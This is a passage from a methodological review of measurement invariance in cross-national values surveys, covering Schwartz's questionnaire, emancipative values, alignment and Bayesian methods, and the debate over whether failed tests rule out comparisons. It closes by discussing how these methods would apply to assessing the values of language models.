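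Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that the index was not comparable across zones or countries, and that only its choice component (pro-choice values) could support cross-national comparison. His supplementary analysis covers all ten zones. In the 2010–2014 wave, the full index failed the configural test, and the model converged only after Sokolov left out the item on freedom of speech in five zones. The equality component had a loading of 0.61 on the index in Protestant Western Europe and 0.07 in South and South-East Asia, so a high score on the index reflects a different combination of attitudes in each place.

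The autonomy and voice items involve ranking or selecting from a list, which ordinary factor analysis handles badly. This may help explain the index's failure, but the equality component also failed the configural test, and its items use ordinary rating scales. Welzel and Inglehart object to the premise of such tests. They argue that an index can be valid for comparing countries even if its items don't correlate within each country.

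The choice component did better only under a more lenient test. Its configural CFI was a perfect 1.000, but this is weak evidence of fit because the component has just three items. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI to 0.911, and also requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.557, the worst scalar result described here. The component passed the more lenient test, an approximate one that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts between groups. Sokolov's conclusion that pro-choice values are comparable depends on that test.

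Sokolov also compared countries' raw and adjusted averages on choice to see how much the adjustment mattered. The two correlated at between 0.905 and 0.935 in three of the four most recent waves he examined, and at 0.817 in the other. Raw averages also overstated the link between pro-choice values and unwillingness to fight for one's country by about 13%.

Whether a model passes can depend on the fit index. Another common index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), measures misfit relative to the complexity of the model, and lower values are better. By this index, the model of emancipative values fitted the pooled data well, and so did every model in the 20-country analysis by Davidov and colleagues, including the scalar model they rejected. Sokolov cites simulations in which even badly wrong models almost always passed the usual RMSEA cut-off of 0.05 once samples reached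 800, which is far smaller than the samples in cross-national surveys.

He also points to earlier work on Inglehart's measure of post-materialism, which is the tendency to put goals such as free speech ahead of economic and physical security. Lianne Ippel, John Gelissen and Guy Moors tested a four-item version in ten Western European countries between 1976 and 1997. The measure was invariant over time in every country except Denmark, but not across the countries. The advantage of comparisons over time is therefore not limited to Schwartz's questionnaire or to two-year intervals.

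### Nineteen values in 49 cultural groups

The 57-item PVQ has three items for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested it on 53,472 people using 32 language versions. Almost all the values reached configural and metric invariance, and the 19 values appeared in the predicted order around the circle.

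This result is better than the short questionnaire's, and it comes from a much more varied set of countries. The extra items probably helped. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each of the four broader groups of values, because modelling values from opposite sides of the circle together tends to produce additional loadings. Davidov and colleagues modelled all the values together and had to add such loadings, so the two tests were not equally demanding.

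Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect scalar invariance, which they say is rarely established with so many groups and such a complex model. They warn that without it, comparisons of averages between cultures can be biased. They consider metric invariance enough to compare how values relate to other variables and how each culture ranks its values. Comparing rankings needs more caution, because if one benevolence item is unusually easy to agree with in a particular language, benevolence can move up that group's ranking even when the loadings are equal across groups.

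### Why items behave differently between countries

To explain why an item differs, researchers usually have to rely on its wording and what they know about the countries. The studies suggest several causes, and more than one may affect the same item.

Translation may be one reason a questionnaire measures values differently across countries. Davidov could separate the same eight values in France and Belgium, which partly share a language, but they are also neighbours, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of language. Careful translation is not enough to make answers comparable. Schwartz himself checked the German and Polish versions of the 40-item questionnaire, and the intercepts still differed for portraits of people who behave properly, are polite, avoid getting sick or care about their country's security.

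An item can also be more relevant to a value in one country than in another. When Sokolov applied the approximate test to individual countries, the worst-fitting countries in two waves of the World Values Survey all had Muslim majorities. In several of them, accepting homosexuality was only weakly related to accepting divorce and abortion. In the 2010 to 2014 wave, with the loading for divorce fixed at 1, the loading for homosexuality averaged 0.75 across all countries but was only 0.38 in Jordan and 0.42 in Palestine. Sokolov attributes this to religion. Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances, so someone can accept those two without accepting homosexuality.

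Religion probably isn't the whole explanation. Bahrain, Lebanon and Pakistan were also among the six worst-fitting countries in that wave, and their loadings on the same item were above average. Pakistan's loading had risen to 1.13, from 0.01 in the 1999 to 2004 wave. Religious doctrine can't easily explain a change that large, and differences in sampling or fieldwork may have contributed.

Sometimes an item measures something besides its intended value. The PVQ uses a portrait of a humble and modest person to measure tradition. The 20-country model needed an extra negative loading of this item on power and achievement, and the item's intercept was one of the five that differed between Denmark and Spain. Cieciuch and Davidov dropped a similar portrait because it loaded at only 0.31 in Germany and seemed to measure humility, which Schwartz's refined theory lists as a separate value. People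 who prize modesty may therefore agree with this item without being more traditional.

Response bias can also shift an item's intercept. Sokolov imagines a respondent in a Muslim-majority country who privately thinks homosexuality can be justified but says under social pressure that it never can, while answering the questions on divorce and abortion honestly. This lowers the score on only one item, so a scalar test can detect it. Such tests can miss a general habit of giving high ratings. That habit is therefore a weaker explanation for the failures, but it may still bias comparisons that pass.

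Differences between samples matter most when researchers recruit whoever is available. In the data from 49 groups, the average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa, and the share of women from 42% in India to 81% in Portugal. Such differences can affect the averages even if the questionnaire works equally well everywhere, but they don't necessarily cause invariance to fail. The German sample in Cieciuch and Davidov's study was 81% female and the Polish sample 58%, but controlling for gender did not change the level of invariance. The European Social Survey, which uses representative samples, also failed the scalar test.

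Survey mode, the way people receive and answer the questions, varied even within that carefully standardised survey. In the first round, 66% of respondents answered the value questions aloud to an interviewer, and another 20% wrote their answers with the interviewer present. About 12% returned the questionnaire by post, almost all of them in Finland, Sweden or Norway. People may be less willing to admit to an interviewer that they want to be rich or admired. Davidov notes that different reactions to the method can make an invariance test fail even when people understand the questions the same way. Because so few people in other countries answered by post, researchers can't easily separate an effect of the method from a difference between the countries.

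## What did survey researchers do when the tests failed?

The great majority of studies that compare countries use sum scores without testing for invariance, according to Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*. Researchers who did run the tests often fell back on partial invariance, but even that tends to fail when there are many countries. Marsh and colleagues (2016), in *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, call scalar invariance "an unachievable ideal". Methodologists have responded with less demanding statistical models and with changes to how researchers score answers and write questions.

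### Comparing only the groups that pass

The simplest remedy is to leave out the groups that fail. Zercher and colleagues tried this with universalism, the only value with three items in the European Social Survey. They took the 15 countries that participated in all six rounds between 2002 and 2012 and treated each country in each round as a separate group, giving 90 groups and 173,071 respondents.

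The loadings were equal across all 90 groups, but the intercepts were not. The researchers freed the most problematic intercept and still found 53 groups in which at least two of the three items differed. They dropped these groups, which left 37. They lost Denmark and Switzerland in every round because of two portraits, one of someone who listens to people who are different and one of someone who cares for nature.

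This procedure assumes that the items on which the remaining groups agree are free of bias, but a bias that affects every item can pass the test. With the Danes removed, researchers also can't tell whether Danes value universalism more than Swedes do, and the groups that drop out are often the unusual ones that made the comparison interesting. Researchers could remove language models from a ranking in the same way if each model gave enough varied answers to test, but the ranking would then leave out the models that failed.

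### Alignment

Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced the alignment method in 2014 for comparing latent means when some loadings and intercepts differ. It starts from the configural model, with the latent mean set to 0 and the latent variance to 1 in every group. If λ₀ and ν₀ are a group's loading and intercept for an item in that model, the analyst can give the group any other latent mean α and variance ψ without changing the fit, as long as the item's parameters change to

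λ = λ₀ / √ψ

ν = ν₀ − αλ

The software then searches for the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. Each difference between two groups adds a penalty of roughly its square root. One difference of 1.2 therefore adds 1.10, while three differences of 0.4 add 1.90 in total, so the solution tends to contain many differences close to zero and a few large ones.

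The earlier example with three benevolence items shows why the square root matters. Both groups had a latent mean of 4, and the third item's intercept was 1.2 higher in the second group. The table lists three possible latent means for that group and the intercept differences each one implies.

| Latent mean of second group | Differences in the three intercepts | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
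|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 4.5 | −0.4, −0.4, 0.8 | 2.16 | 0.96 |
| 5.5 | −1.2, −1.2, 0 | 2.19 | 2.88 |

Alignment gives the correct answer of 4. A method that minimised squared differences would give 4.5, the same wrong answer as the scalar model. But if two of the three items had the raised intercept, alignment would give 5.5 and flag the one unbiased item as biased.

The alignment method assumes that the true parameters are the ones with the least non-invariance. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this usually holds when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ and the differences are spread across the groups, although alignment has also worked when half the parameters differed.

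Rudnev (2019), in *Alignment method for measurement invariance*, applies the method to attitudes to sexual and reproductive morality in ten countries of the World Values Survey. The four items ask whether homosexuality, prostitution, abortion and divorce can be justified. Constraining the loadings to be equal across countries lowered CFI from 0.995 to 0.969, so the metric model failed. Alignment then flagged 25 of the 80 loadings and intercepts (31%) as different, well above the rule of thumb. The software still ranked the countries by their estimated means, with Australia first and Turkey last. Rudnev warns that the software estimates these means whether or not they are comparable, and that researchers should take them seriously only if other evidence supports approximate invariance.

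Rudnev also recommends a simulation, in which the analyst generates artificial data from the estimated parameters and checks whether alignment recovers the latent means. With 100 respondents per country, the recovered means correlated at 0.97 with the true ones on average, slightly below the 0.98 that Asparouhov and Muthén suggest. This check can reveal that the samples are too small, but not that the original alignment solution was wrong, because the artificial data are generated from that solution.

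Researchers could apply the alignment method to many language models if the configural model fits them all and most items are unbiased. The second condition is doubtful if instruction tuning changes how a model answers nearly every item.

### Bayesian approximate invariance

Bayesian approximate invariance is meant for situations in which nearly every parameter differs a little. The analyst gives the difference between two countries' intercepts a prior centred on zero with a small variance, rather than fixing the difference at exactly zero. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. If the variance is 0.01, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.20 of zero, and if it is 0.05, within 0.44.

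The estimates are a compromise between the prior and the data. The analyst looks for parameters whose estimates fall outside the permitted range, frees them and fits the model again. Researchers judge the fit with the posterior predictive p-value, which compares the observed data with data generated from the fitted model. A value around 0.5 indicates a good fit, and a value near zero indicates a poor one.

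The method assumes that the differences are small and cancel out, both within and between groups. A single large difference distorts the estimates, as the last column of the table suggests, because the prior pulls the biased item towards the average and pushes the unbiased items away from their true values. Leitgöb and colleagues also cite work in which the choice of prior affected the ranking of countries even though the models seemed to fit well.

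Simulations suggest that variances of 0.01 or 0.05 don't distort the conclusions. But a permitted difference of 0.44 is large on a six-point scale. Most national averages changed by far less than that between the first two rounds of the European Social Survey, so those changes can be interpreted only if the permitted differences cancel out almost completely.

The approach might suit comparisons of one language model under many prompt wordings, where small random differences are likely, but the researcher would need to justify the variance in advance.

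### What the approximate tests recovered

When Zercher and colleagues applied the Bayesian test to universalism, with a variance of 0.05, they could keep 73 of the 90 groups, compared with 37 under the exact test. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, examined all four of Schwartz's broader categories of values in the same 15 countries. Openness to change and self-enhancement reached approximate invariance in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation did so only in some countries. Self-transcendence includes benevolence and universalism, so the approximate test helps least with values that often appear in claims about language models.

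*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) found a larger improvement outside the European Social Survey. The study used the 57-item PVQ, without nine items that had performed poorly, in eight countries. The exact test had supported scalar invariance for ten of the 19 narrower values, and the approximate test supported it for all 19. The samples had between 201 and 547 people, most of them women, and did not represent the countries' populations.

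The result for universalism is less secure than it looks from the 73 groups kept. With all 90 groups, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.000. It rose to 0.052 after the researchers dropped 17 groups and freed the parameters that fitted worst. That was just high enough for them to accept the model, but far from the 0.5 that would indicate a good fit.

The choice of method also changed the results. Across the 73 groups, raw averages correlated at 0.997 with the latent means from the exact model, but only at 0.851 with those from the approximate model. In Poland, raw averages for universalism rose considerably between 2002 and 2012, while the approximate model showed no change. In Ireland, the raw averages stayed level, but the approximate model showed a slight rise.

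Zercher and colleagues conclude that the raw averages and the exact model are biased, since only the approximate model fits acceptably. But the approximate model passed narrowly, so the disagreement between the methods is better evidence that the results depend on the method than that the approximate means are right. The Polish and Irish results are surprising because earlier tests had found that comparisons within a country usually hold. Intercepts may have drifted over the ten years, or the pooled model may have pulled each country's parameters toward those of the others.

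### Clusters of comparable countries

Alignment and the Bayesian method both treat most groups as similar and the rest as exceptions. This can mislead if countries fall into several clusters, for example by region or religion. The largest cluster then becomes the norm, and countries in other clusters look like outliers even if they are comparable within their own cluster.

Researchers can use mixture multigroup factor analysis to look for such clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters and which parameters, such as loadings and intercepts, must be equal within each one. Latent means may still differ from country to country. The software then estimates each cluster's parameters and the probability that each country belongs to it. The analyst repeats this with other numbers of clusters and compares the fit.

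The method assumes that a small number of clusters can describe the differences between countries. Using too few clusters groups countries that are not comparable, while using too many separates countries that are. If countries share loadings but have different intercepts, the analyst has to cluster them in two steps. Even a successful analysis only lets researchers compare averages within a cluster, so they can't produce a single ranking of all the countries.

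Rudnev's Measurement Invariance Explorer, a simpler tool, can test every pair of countries and draw a line between two if the scalar constraints lower CFI by less than 0.01. These lines don't always form neat clusters, as the earlier comparisons of Danes, Spaniards and Belgians showed.

Researchers can also define the clusters in advance. If they require equal parameters over time within each country but not between countries, they can estimate how each country changed without ranking the countries. Cluster analysis of language models would need dozens of models and many answers from each, but with predefined clusters, researchers could track a few models across their checkpoints.

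### Centring and balanced keying

The standard correction for the PVQ is centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. It assumes that the average reflects how the person uses the scale, not how much they care about values in general. Centring fits Schwartz's theory, which is mainly about how important a value is to someone relative to their other values.

Centring makes the scores depend on each other. If every value has the same number of items, a person's ten centred scores add up to zero. Their correlations must then be negative on average, at −1/9 if all ten have the same variance, even if the underlying values are unrelated. Nine of the scores also determine the tenth, so researchers can't enter all ten into a regression or fit an ordinary factor model to them. They usually have to test invariance on the raw answers, even if they later compare centred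 ones.

Centring barely corrects the bias from a single item. Suppose one of the 57 items in the longest PVQ has an intercept 1.2 points too high in one group. That item is one of three measuring its value, so the value's score rises by 0.4, while the average of all 57 ratings rises by only 0.02. Centring subtracts that average, which leaves a bias of 0.38 in the value and lowers the other 18 values by 0.02 each. Centring also doesn't remove differences in how widely people spread their ratings. Someone who rates benevolence 5 and power 3 may have the same priorities as someone who rates them 6 and 2 but tends to use the ends of the scale, yet their centred scores will differ.

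Researchers already centre the scores of language models, which only requires the model to complete the whole questionnaire.

Balanced keying builds the correction into the questionnaire by reversing half the items, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out of the average.

This works if the habit affects both kinds of item equally and respondents notice the reversal. It does not correct for respondents trying to look good. Someone who wants to appear caring agrees more with the ordinary items and less with the reversed ones. Once the researcher flips the reversed answers, both kinds of item raise the score, so the bias remains in full. To use balanced keying with language models, researchers would have to write reversed portraits for the PVQ and check that each model handles the reversals correctly.

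### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues published another solution in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people, whose descriptions are the same for everyone. The ratings of the fictional people show how each respondent uses the scale.

Suppose two people rate from 1 to 6 how important they find helping those close to them. They then rate three characters. Anna rarely helps her family, Ben helps his when asked, and Carla rearranges her week to help hers.

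| | Self | Anna | Ben | Carla | Position of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Between Ben and Carla |
| Second respondent | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Same as Ben |

The second respondent has the higher self-rating but gives high ratings to everyone. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among that respondent's ratings of the characters. With three characters there are seven positions, from 1 (below Anna) to 7 (above Carla). The first respondent gets a 5 and the second a 4, which reverses their order.

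King and colleagues applied the method to political efficacy, the sense of having a say in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers took the vignettes into account.

The method assumes that respondents judge themselves and the characters by the same standard, which is false if they are more lenient with themselves. It also assumes that everyone sees the same level of the trait in each character, which is false if, say, Carla seems generous in one country and merely dutiful in another. Some respondents give two characters the same rating or rank them in an unexpected order, and the method may then give only a range of possible positions for them.

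A researcher could easily add vignettes to a prompt, but would need evidence that the model rates itself and the characters in them by the same standard. It may not do so if developers have trained it to describe itself in a particular way.

### Better questions, translations and probing

Leitgöb and colleagues argue that even the most elaborate statistical model can't fully make up for poor questions. They cite experiments in which 5-, 7- and 11-point scales did not reach metric or scalar invariance with one another. Smaller changes, such as rewording the middle option, did little harm. Questions that ask about two things at once also caused strong violations of invariance.

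Schwartz and his colleagues removed this last problem when they revised the PVQ. Earlier portraits often had two sentences, one about what mattered to the person and one about what they wanted or felt. The 57-item version uses single sentences that all refer to importance. It also has three items for every value, which makes it easier to find two that work the same way everywhere. Cieciuch and Davidov had given the same reason for the 40-item version's advantage over the 21-item one. For language models, the remedy would be to write short, single-topic items and use the same answer format for every model.

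Survey methodologists recommend translating questionnaires with a team procedure called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators work independently, then meet a reviewer to settle the wording of each item. An adjudicator approves the result, and the team tests it on people from the target population. The team also records its decisions, so that if an item later fails an invariance test, researchers can check whether it was hard to translate.

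Methodologists developed TRAPD, in which a team translates the questionnaire and pretests it, as an alternative to relying on back-translation. The procedure for translating the PVQ depends heavily on back-translation, which may miss an awkward, literal translation because the wording can return to English almost perfectly. TRAPD assumes that a wording exists that means the same in both languages. Researchers who question a model in several languages could use a TRAPD team's translations, but they would have to repeat the pretest on the model itself, because a wording that works for native speakers may not work for the model.

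Researchers can also ask respondents what they took a question to mean. In a cognitive interview, the respondent thinks aloud while answering, or the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as what a term means to them. Each round usually involves 5 to 15 people. Web probing puts the follow-up question on the next screen of an online survey, which allows much larger samples, but there is no interviewer to ask about an unclear answer.

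One web probing study asked 3,695 people in six countries about an item on civil disobedience, part of a scale on democratic rights. Respondents in Canada and the United States associated the term with violence, while those in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not. Katharina Meitinger combined probing with an invariance test of questions about national pride in five countries. The questions reached metric but not scalar invariance, and the probes suggested why. Many Mexicans had read an item about their country's social security system as a question about public safety. Americans mostly thought of pensions and Spaniards of health care, while Germans and Britons had a wide range of benefits in mind.

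Probing explains why a test failed but doesn't produce comparable scores, so researchers still have to rewrite the item and collect new data. It also relies on people being able to report how they understood a question. This is harder to assume of language models, because a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect what produced it. A researcher would need to test the explanation by rewording the item and checking that the rating changes as the explanation implies.

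## Does a failed test show that scores cannot be compared?

Alignment, clustering and the other remedies all assume that a failed test indicates a problem with the scores. Welzel and Inglehart (2016) rejected this view in their reply to Alemán and Woods's criticism of emancipative values. Rudnev disagreed with them in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), although his own models of the same values had failed to converge because there was too much non-invariance.

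In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023, first online 2021) made a fuller case. They argue that answer scales with fixed ends can make a test fail even when everyone understands the questions the same way. They also argue that the parts of an index need not correlate, and that the best evidence for a measure is how well it predicts other things.

### Answers near the end of the scale

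When a country's average is close to either end of a scale, its answers can vary less. On a scale from a to b, answers with mean m can't have a variance above (m − a)(b − m). On a scale from 1 to 6, this limit is 6.25 at a mean of 3.5 and 0.96 at a mean of 5.8.

Correlations can shrink too. If 50% of people say yes to one question and 60% to another, the correlation between their answers can be at most 0.82. If the figures are 90% and 99%, the limit is 0.30. Factor models use variances and correlations, so Welzel concludes in *Measurement Equivalence?* that countries with very different averages will seem to differ in how strongly the items correlate, regardless of how respondents understood them.

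A small example shows how this produces a failed test. Suppose everyone answers the first item with their latent value and the second with their latent value plus one, but the highest possible answer is 6. Each group has three respondents, and the second group's latent values are two points higher than the first group's.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
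| Answers to item 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Answers to item 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 6 |
| Mean of item 2 | 4.00 | 5.67 |
| Standard deviation of item 2 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Loading of item 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Intercept of item 2 | 1.0 | 3.17 |

The last two rows come from fitting a straight line to each group's answers. The second item's loading halves and its intercept triples, so the metric and scalar tests should both fail. But respondents with the same latent value give the same answers in both groups, which is what Meredith's definition of invariance requires.

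Welzel and colleagues are therefore right that a failed test can be an artefact, but the artefact comes from fitting a straight line to answers that have a maximum. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models use thresholds instead of a straight line, so the second item could be invariant under them. Their objection answers the claim that arithmetic undermines invariance testing in general, though many published tests treated the answers as continuous.

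Using thresholds also has limits. If everyone in a group answers 6, no model can estimate how far above the threshold they are. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is not enough to make raw averages of such answers comparable. In the example, the latent means differ by 2, but the average scores differ by only 1.83 because of the ceiling.

The scale-end argument suggests another reason why countries in the European Social Survey passed the test when researchers compared each country with itself two years later. Each country's average had barely moved, so any squeezing at the ends of the scale was about the same in both rounds.

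It can't explain every failure. An item whose average is in the middle of the scale in both groups has room to vary, so a large difference in its intercept needs another explanation. Researchers have sometimes found one. *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of quality-of-life questionnaires in Dutch and Spanish, in which failures of invariance coincided with differences in how people understood the terms. Meitinger's probes about social security had shown the same for national pride.

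Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert replied to their critics in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), where they offered a mathematical proof that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They concluded that the usual tests are inconclusive when averages differ. This does not show that the scores are comparable, so researchers still need other evidence.

### Indexes whose parts need not correlate

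The factor model is reflective, meaning it treats the answers as effects of the construct. If benevolence makes people agree with three items, the three answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the items make up the construct instead. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption. Researchers can add up the units people drink as beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers don't tend to drink wine.

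Welzel and colleagues consider emancipative values formative in this sense. In a reply on Rudnev's website, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel calls the principle "compositional substitutability". Two countries can reach the same total through very different mixtures of answers, and the mixtures are interchangeable if equal totals have the same consequences. Low correlations between the items would then be no reason to reject the index.

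Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, finds this plausible for some constructs. He examined a World Values Survey measure of authoritarian ideas of democracy, in which about 90,000 people in 60 countries rated how essential it is to democracy that religious authorities interpret the laws, that the army takes over when the government is incompetent, and that people obey their rulers. The items failed even the configural test, and some loadings were negative. Sokolov argues that there is no reason to expect people who confuse democracy with military rule to also confuse it with theocracy, but that someone who confuses it with both misunderstands it more.

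Differences between countries support his view. Average religiosity explained 53% of the variation in countries' averages on the religious item, while a measure of political repression explained 64% of the variation on the army item. The two misunderstandings seem to have different causes, so a factor model that assumes they share one cause is probably wrong.

Even a formative measure is comparable only if each item measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. If people in one country report only half the wine they drink, their total for alcohol will be too low, even though nobody expects wine and beer drinking to correlate. Sokolov notes that a simple sum also assumes that items have no measurement error and contribute equally.

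The formative view also removes a way of finding such problems, because it makes no prediction about how the items should correlate. Meuleman and colleagues criticise Welzel and colleagues for not discussing this drawback, and for offering too little theoretical argument that values are formative. That criticism is especially strong for Schwartz's questionnaire, where the portraits written for one value are supposed to be different signs of the same goal. If they don't correlate in one group, the theory suggests that something has gone wrong.

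### Predicting other things

Welzel considers measures equivalent when equal scores have equal consequences. As evidence, he uses a nomological network, meaning the relations that theory predicts between a construct and other variables. For example, emancipative values should be more common in democratic countries. Welzel and colleagues find that differences in how the items correlate within countries don't weaken the relations between the index of emancipative values and such variables.

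They also point out that these relations are much stronger between countries than between individuals, because averaging a national sample removes random error. Sokolov's slides show the weakness of this argument in one line of algebra. Write the observed answer of person i in country j as

x*ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ + uⱼ

where x is the true score, ε is random error, and u is a bias that everyone in the country shares. Averaging over many people removes ε, but the country's average is still off by u.

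If the bias u is unrelated to everything else, it mostly adds noise. Suppose the true averages have a variance of 1 across countries and u has a variance of 0.25. A regression of some outcome on the observed averages then gives 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the true slope. The bias makes the relation look weaker than it is, so it is reassuring to find a relation despite it.

But the bias may also be related to the outcome. If people in repressive countries hide liberal views from interviewers, a survey will understate those views where democracy is weakest. If the variances stay the same, but the true averages are unrelated to democracy and the bias correlates with it at 0.8, the bias alone will produce the expected relation, with the observed averages correlating with democracy at (0.8 × 0.5) / √1.25 = 0.36.

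Meuleman and colleagues argue that testing a measure against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. They give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, using earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and data on the choice component of emancipative values. They are more sympathetic to Welzel's complaint than Meuleman and colleagues are, and agree that factor analysis misleads when the data violate its assumptions. Sokolov's supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* also contains a simulation in which bias between countries adds to the correlations between attitudes.

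Sokolov's slides include a practical check that compares the expected predictors with measures of response bias. For the item on religious authorities, a country's tendency to agree with survey statements explained 26% of the variation in country averages, about half as much as religiosity did. He takes this as evidence that the averages mostly reflect real differences. Still, 26% is a lot for a habit unrelated to democracy, although some of it may overlap with what religiosity explains.

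The circularity that Meuleman and colleagues describe is only partial, because a prediction can fail. If a score were mostly noise, it would be unlikely to predict democracy, religiosity and economic development in the expected directions. Correlations with such outside variables can show that a score contains information about the construct. They are much weaker evidence about the gap between any two countries, because two countries can be in the wrong order even when the correlation across 60 is strong.

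Kusano and colleagues resumed the argument in *The mismeasure of culture* (2025). They point out that invariance testing grew out of concerns about whether institutions select individuals fairly, and argue that its assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparing societies. They use a scale of system justification, the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair, to show how variables outside the scale could support comparisons without invariance. They prefer openly non-invariant scores to partial or approximate invariance.

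A commentary on their article, *The mismeasure of comparability*, tests this proposal in a simulation based on their data. Shifts in intercepts or thresholds weakened the correlations between countries' scores and outside variables and made them less stable. These shifts inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran the other way. Adjusting the total scores for demographic differences did not remove the bias, because it was in individual items. The historical point about fairness is sound, but it does not correct the bias in the averages.

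### How much difference does it make in practice?

Much of the dispute matters less if simple averages and elaborate models give the same results. Bratt checked this for social and political trust, not values, using the answers of 546,954 people in 39 countries from all 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Three items measured each kind of trust on a scale from 0 to 10. Scalar invariance failed across countries. Bratt then compared simple national averages with latent means from the alignment method.

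Within each round, the two sets of national scores correlated at 0.994 or more for social trust and 0.983 or more for political trust. Even answers to a single question correlated with the aligned scores at about 0.96 or higher. The choice of method made little difference to how European countries ranked on trust.

It mattered more for changes within a country. Most of the correlations over time were above 0.98, but those for political trust were 0.904 in the United Kingdom and only 0.786 in Belgium. Simple averages also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. In the first round, countries' intervals for political trust overlapped in 5.8% of comparisons when Bratt used simple averages, compared with 9.8% when he used aligned scores. A researcher using simple averages would therefore report some differences with too much confidence.

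Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, while there was no similar fall in countries that kept interviewers. Bratt had expected this, because people tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer.

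The alignment method did not detect the change. In the 23 countries that took part in rounds 9 to 11, it flagged 18.3% of the parameters for political trust as non-invariant in round 10, fewer than in the round before (27.1%) or after (23.0%). This is probably because the new data-collection method lowered the answers to all the items together, and the alignment method counts a shift like that as lower trust. Simple averages contain the same error. Passing the test was misleading here, and the researcher needed to know how each country had collected its data.

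The high correlations may not carry over to other constructs either, since Zercher and colleagues found a looser match for universalism.

### Comparing groups without invariance

The methodologists Robitzsch and Lüdtke went further in 2023 and denied that meaningful comparisons require invariance. In *To Check or Not to Check?*, Robitzsch calls invariance "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a valid measure. Invariance tests miss an influence that affects all items equally, as they did in Bratt's data, so invariance isn't sufficient. He argues that it isn't necessary either, because items may legitimately work differently in different groups. For example, he sees no reason why six questions about self-concept must all work the same way for men and women before researchers can compare the two groups.

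A researcher could report the average difference between two groups over a fixed set of items, even if the difference varies from item to item. Doctors can likewise report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. Leaving out the items that vary most would change what the questionnaire measures.

This is a reasonable defence of a modest claim. In the earlier example with three benevolence items, the second group scored 1.2 points higher on one item and the same on the other two. The average difference of 0.4 correctly describes the answers to that questionnaire. Whether the second group is more benevolent depends on why the one item differs and whether those three items are the right ones. If the questionnaire had ten items and only that one differed, the average difference would have been 0.12.

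One way to account for this is to treat the items as a sample of the questions a researcher might have asked. The three differences of 0, 0 and 1.2 have a standard deviation of 0.69, so their average has a standard error of 0.69 / √3 = 0.40. The estimated difference is 0.4 plus or minus 0.4, which is little evidence of a general difference. But this method doesn't help when every item is biased in the same direction, because the differences will be similar and the standard error will be small.

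Funder and Gardiner (2024) object mainly to how researchers use the tests. Bratt quotes their complaint that the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion is unhelpful and unscientific. They worry that a psychologist who collects data in several countries will have more trouble publishing than one who studies only students on their own campus. They also question judging simple averages against latent means, since this assumes that the latent means are better. Their concern about incentives is a good reason to publish comparisons that fail a test and report the failure, but it doesn't show whether the averages are biased.

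Some recent work treats a failed test as a finding to explain. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (Sterner, Pargent and colleagues, 2024) and the preprint *Don't let MI be misunderstood* both use causal models to investigate why an item behaves differently. This fits the evidence better than automatically ruling out comparisons or automatically allowing them, because a ceiling effect, a mistranslation and a different understanding of a value can all produce the same test result.

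### Which arguments apply to language models?

The scale-end argument probably matters more for language models than for countries. A national sample nearly always contains some people who choose lower answers, but a model may rate a benevolence portrait 6 in all 300 runs. Its answers then have no variance, so their correlations with other answers are undefined. If a test fails or can't be run for this reason, that is little evidence about whether the model interprets the item differently. Two models that always answer 6 may also differ a great deal in ways the item can't measure. Items that draw less extreme answers would help more than a better statistical model.

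The case for formative measures depends on what the researcher is adding up. It is weak for Schwartz's values, for the reason already given, but more convincing for a benchmark that combines separate behaviours, such as refusing to help with fraud and refusing to help with weapons. Developers might train a model on one and neglect the other, so the two needn't correlate. Each part of the benchmark would still have to be scored the same way for every model.

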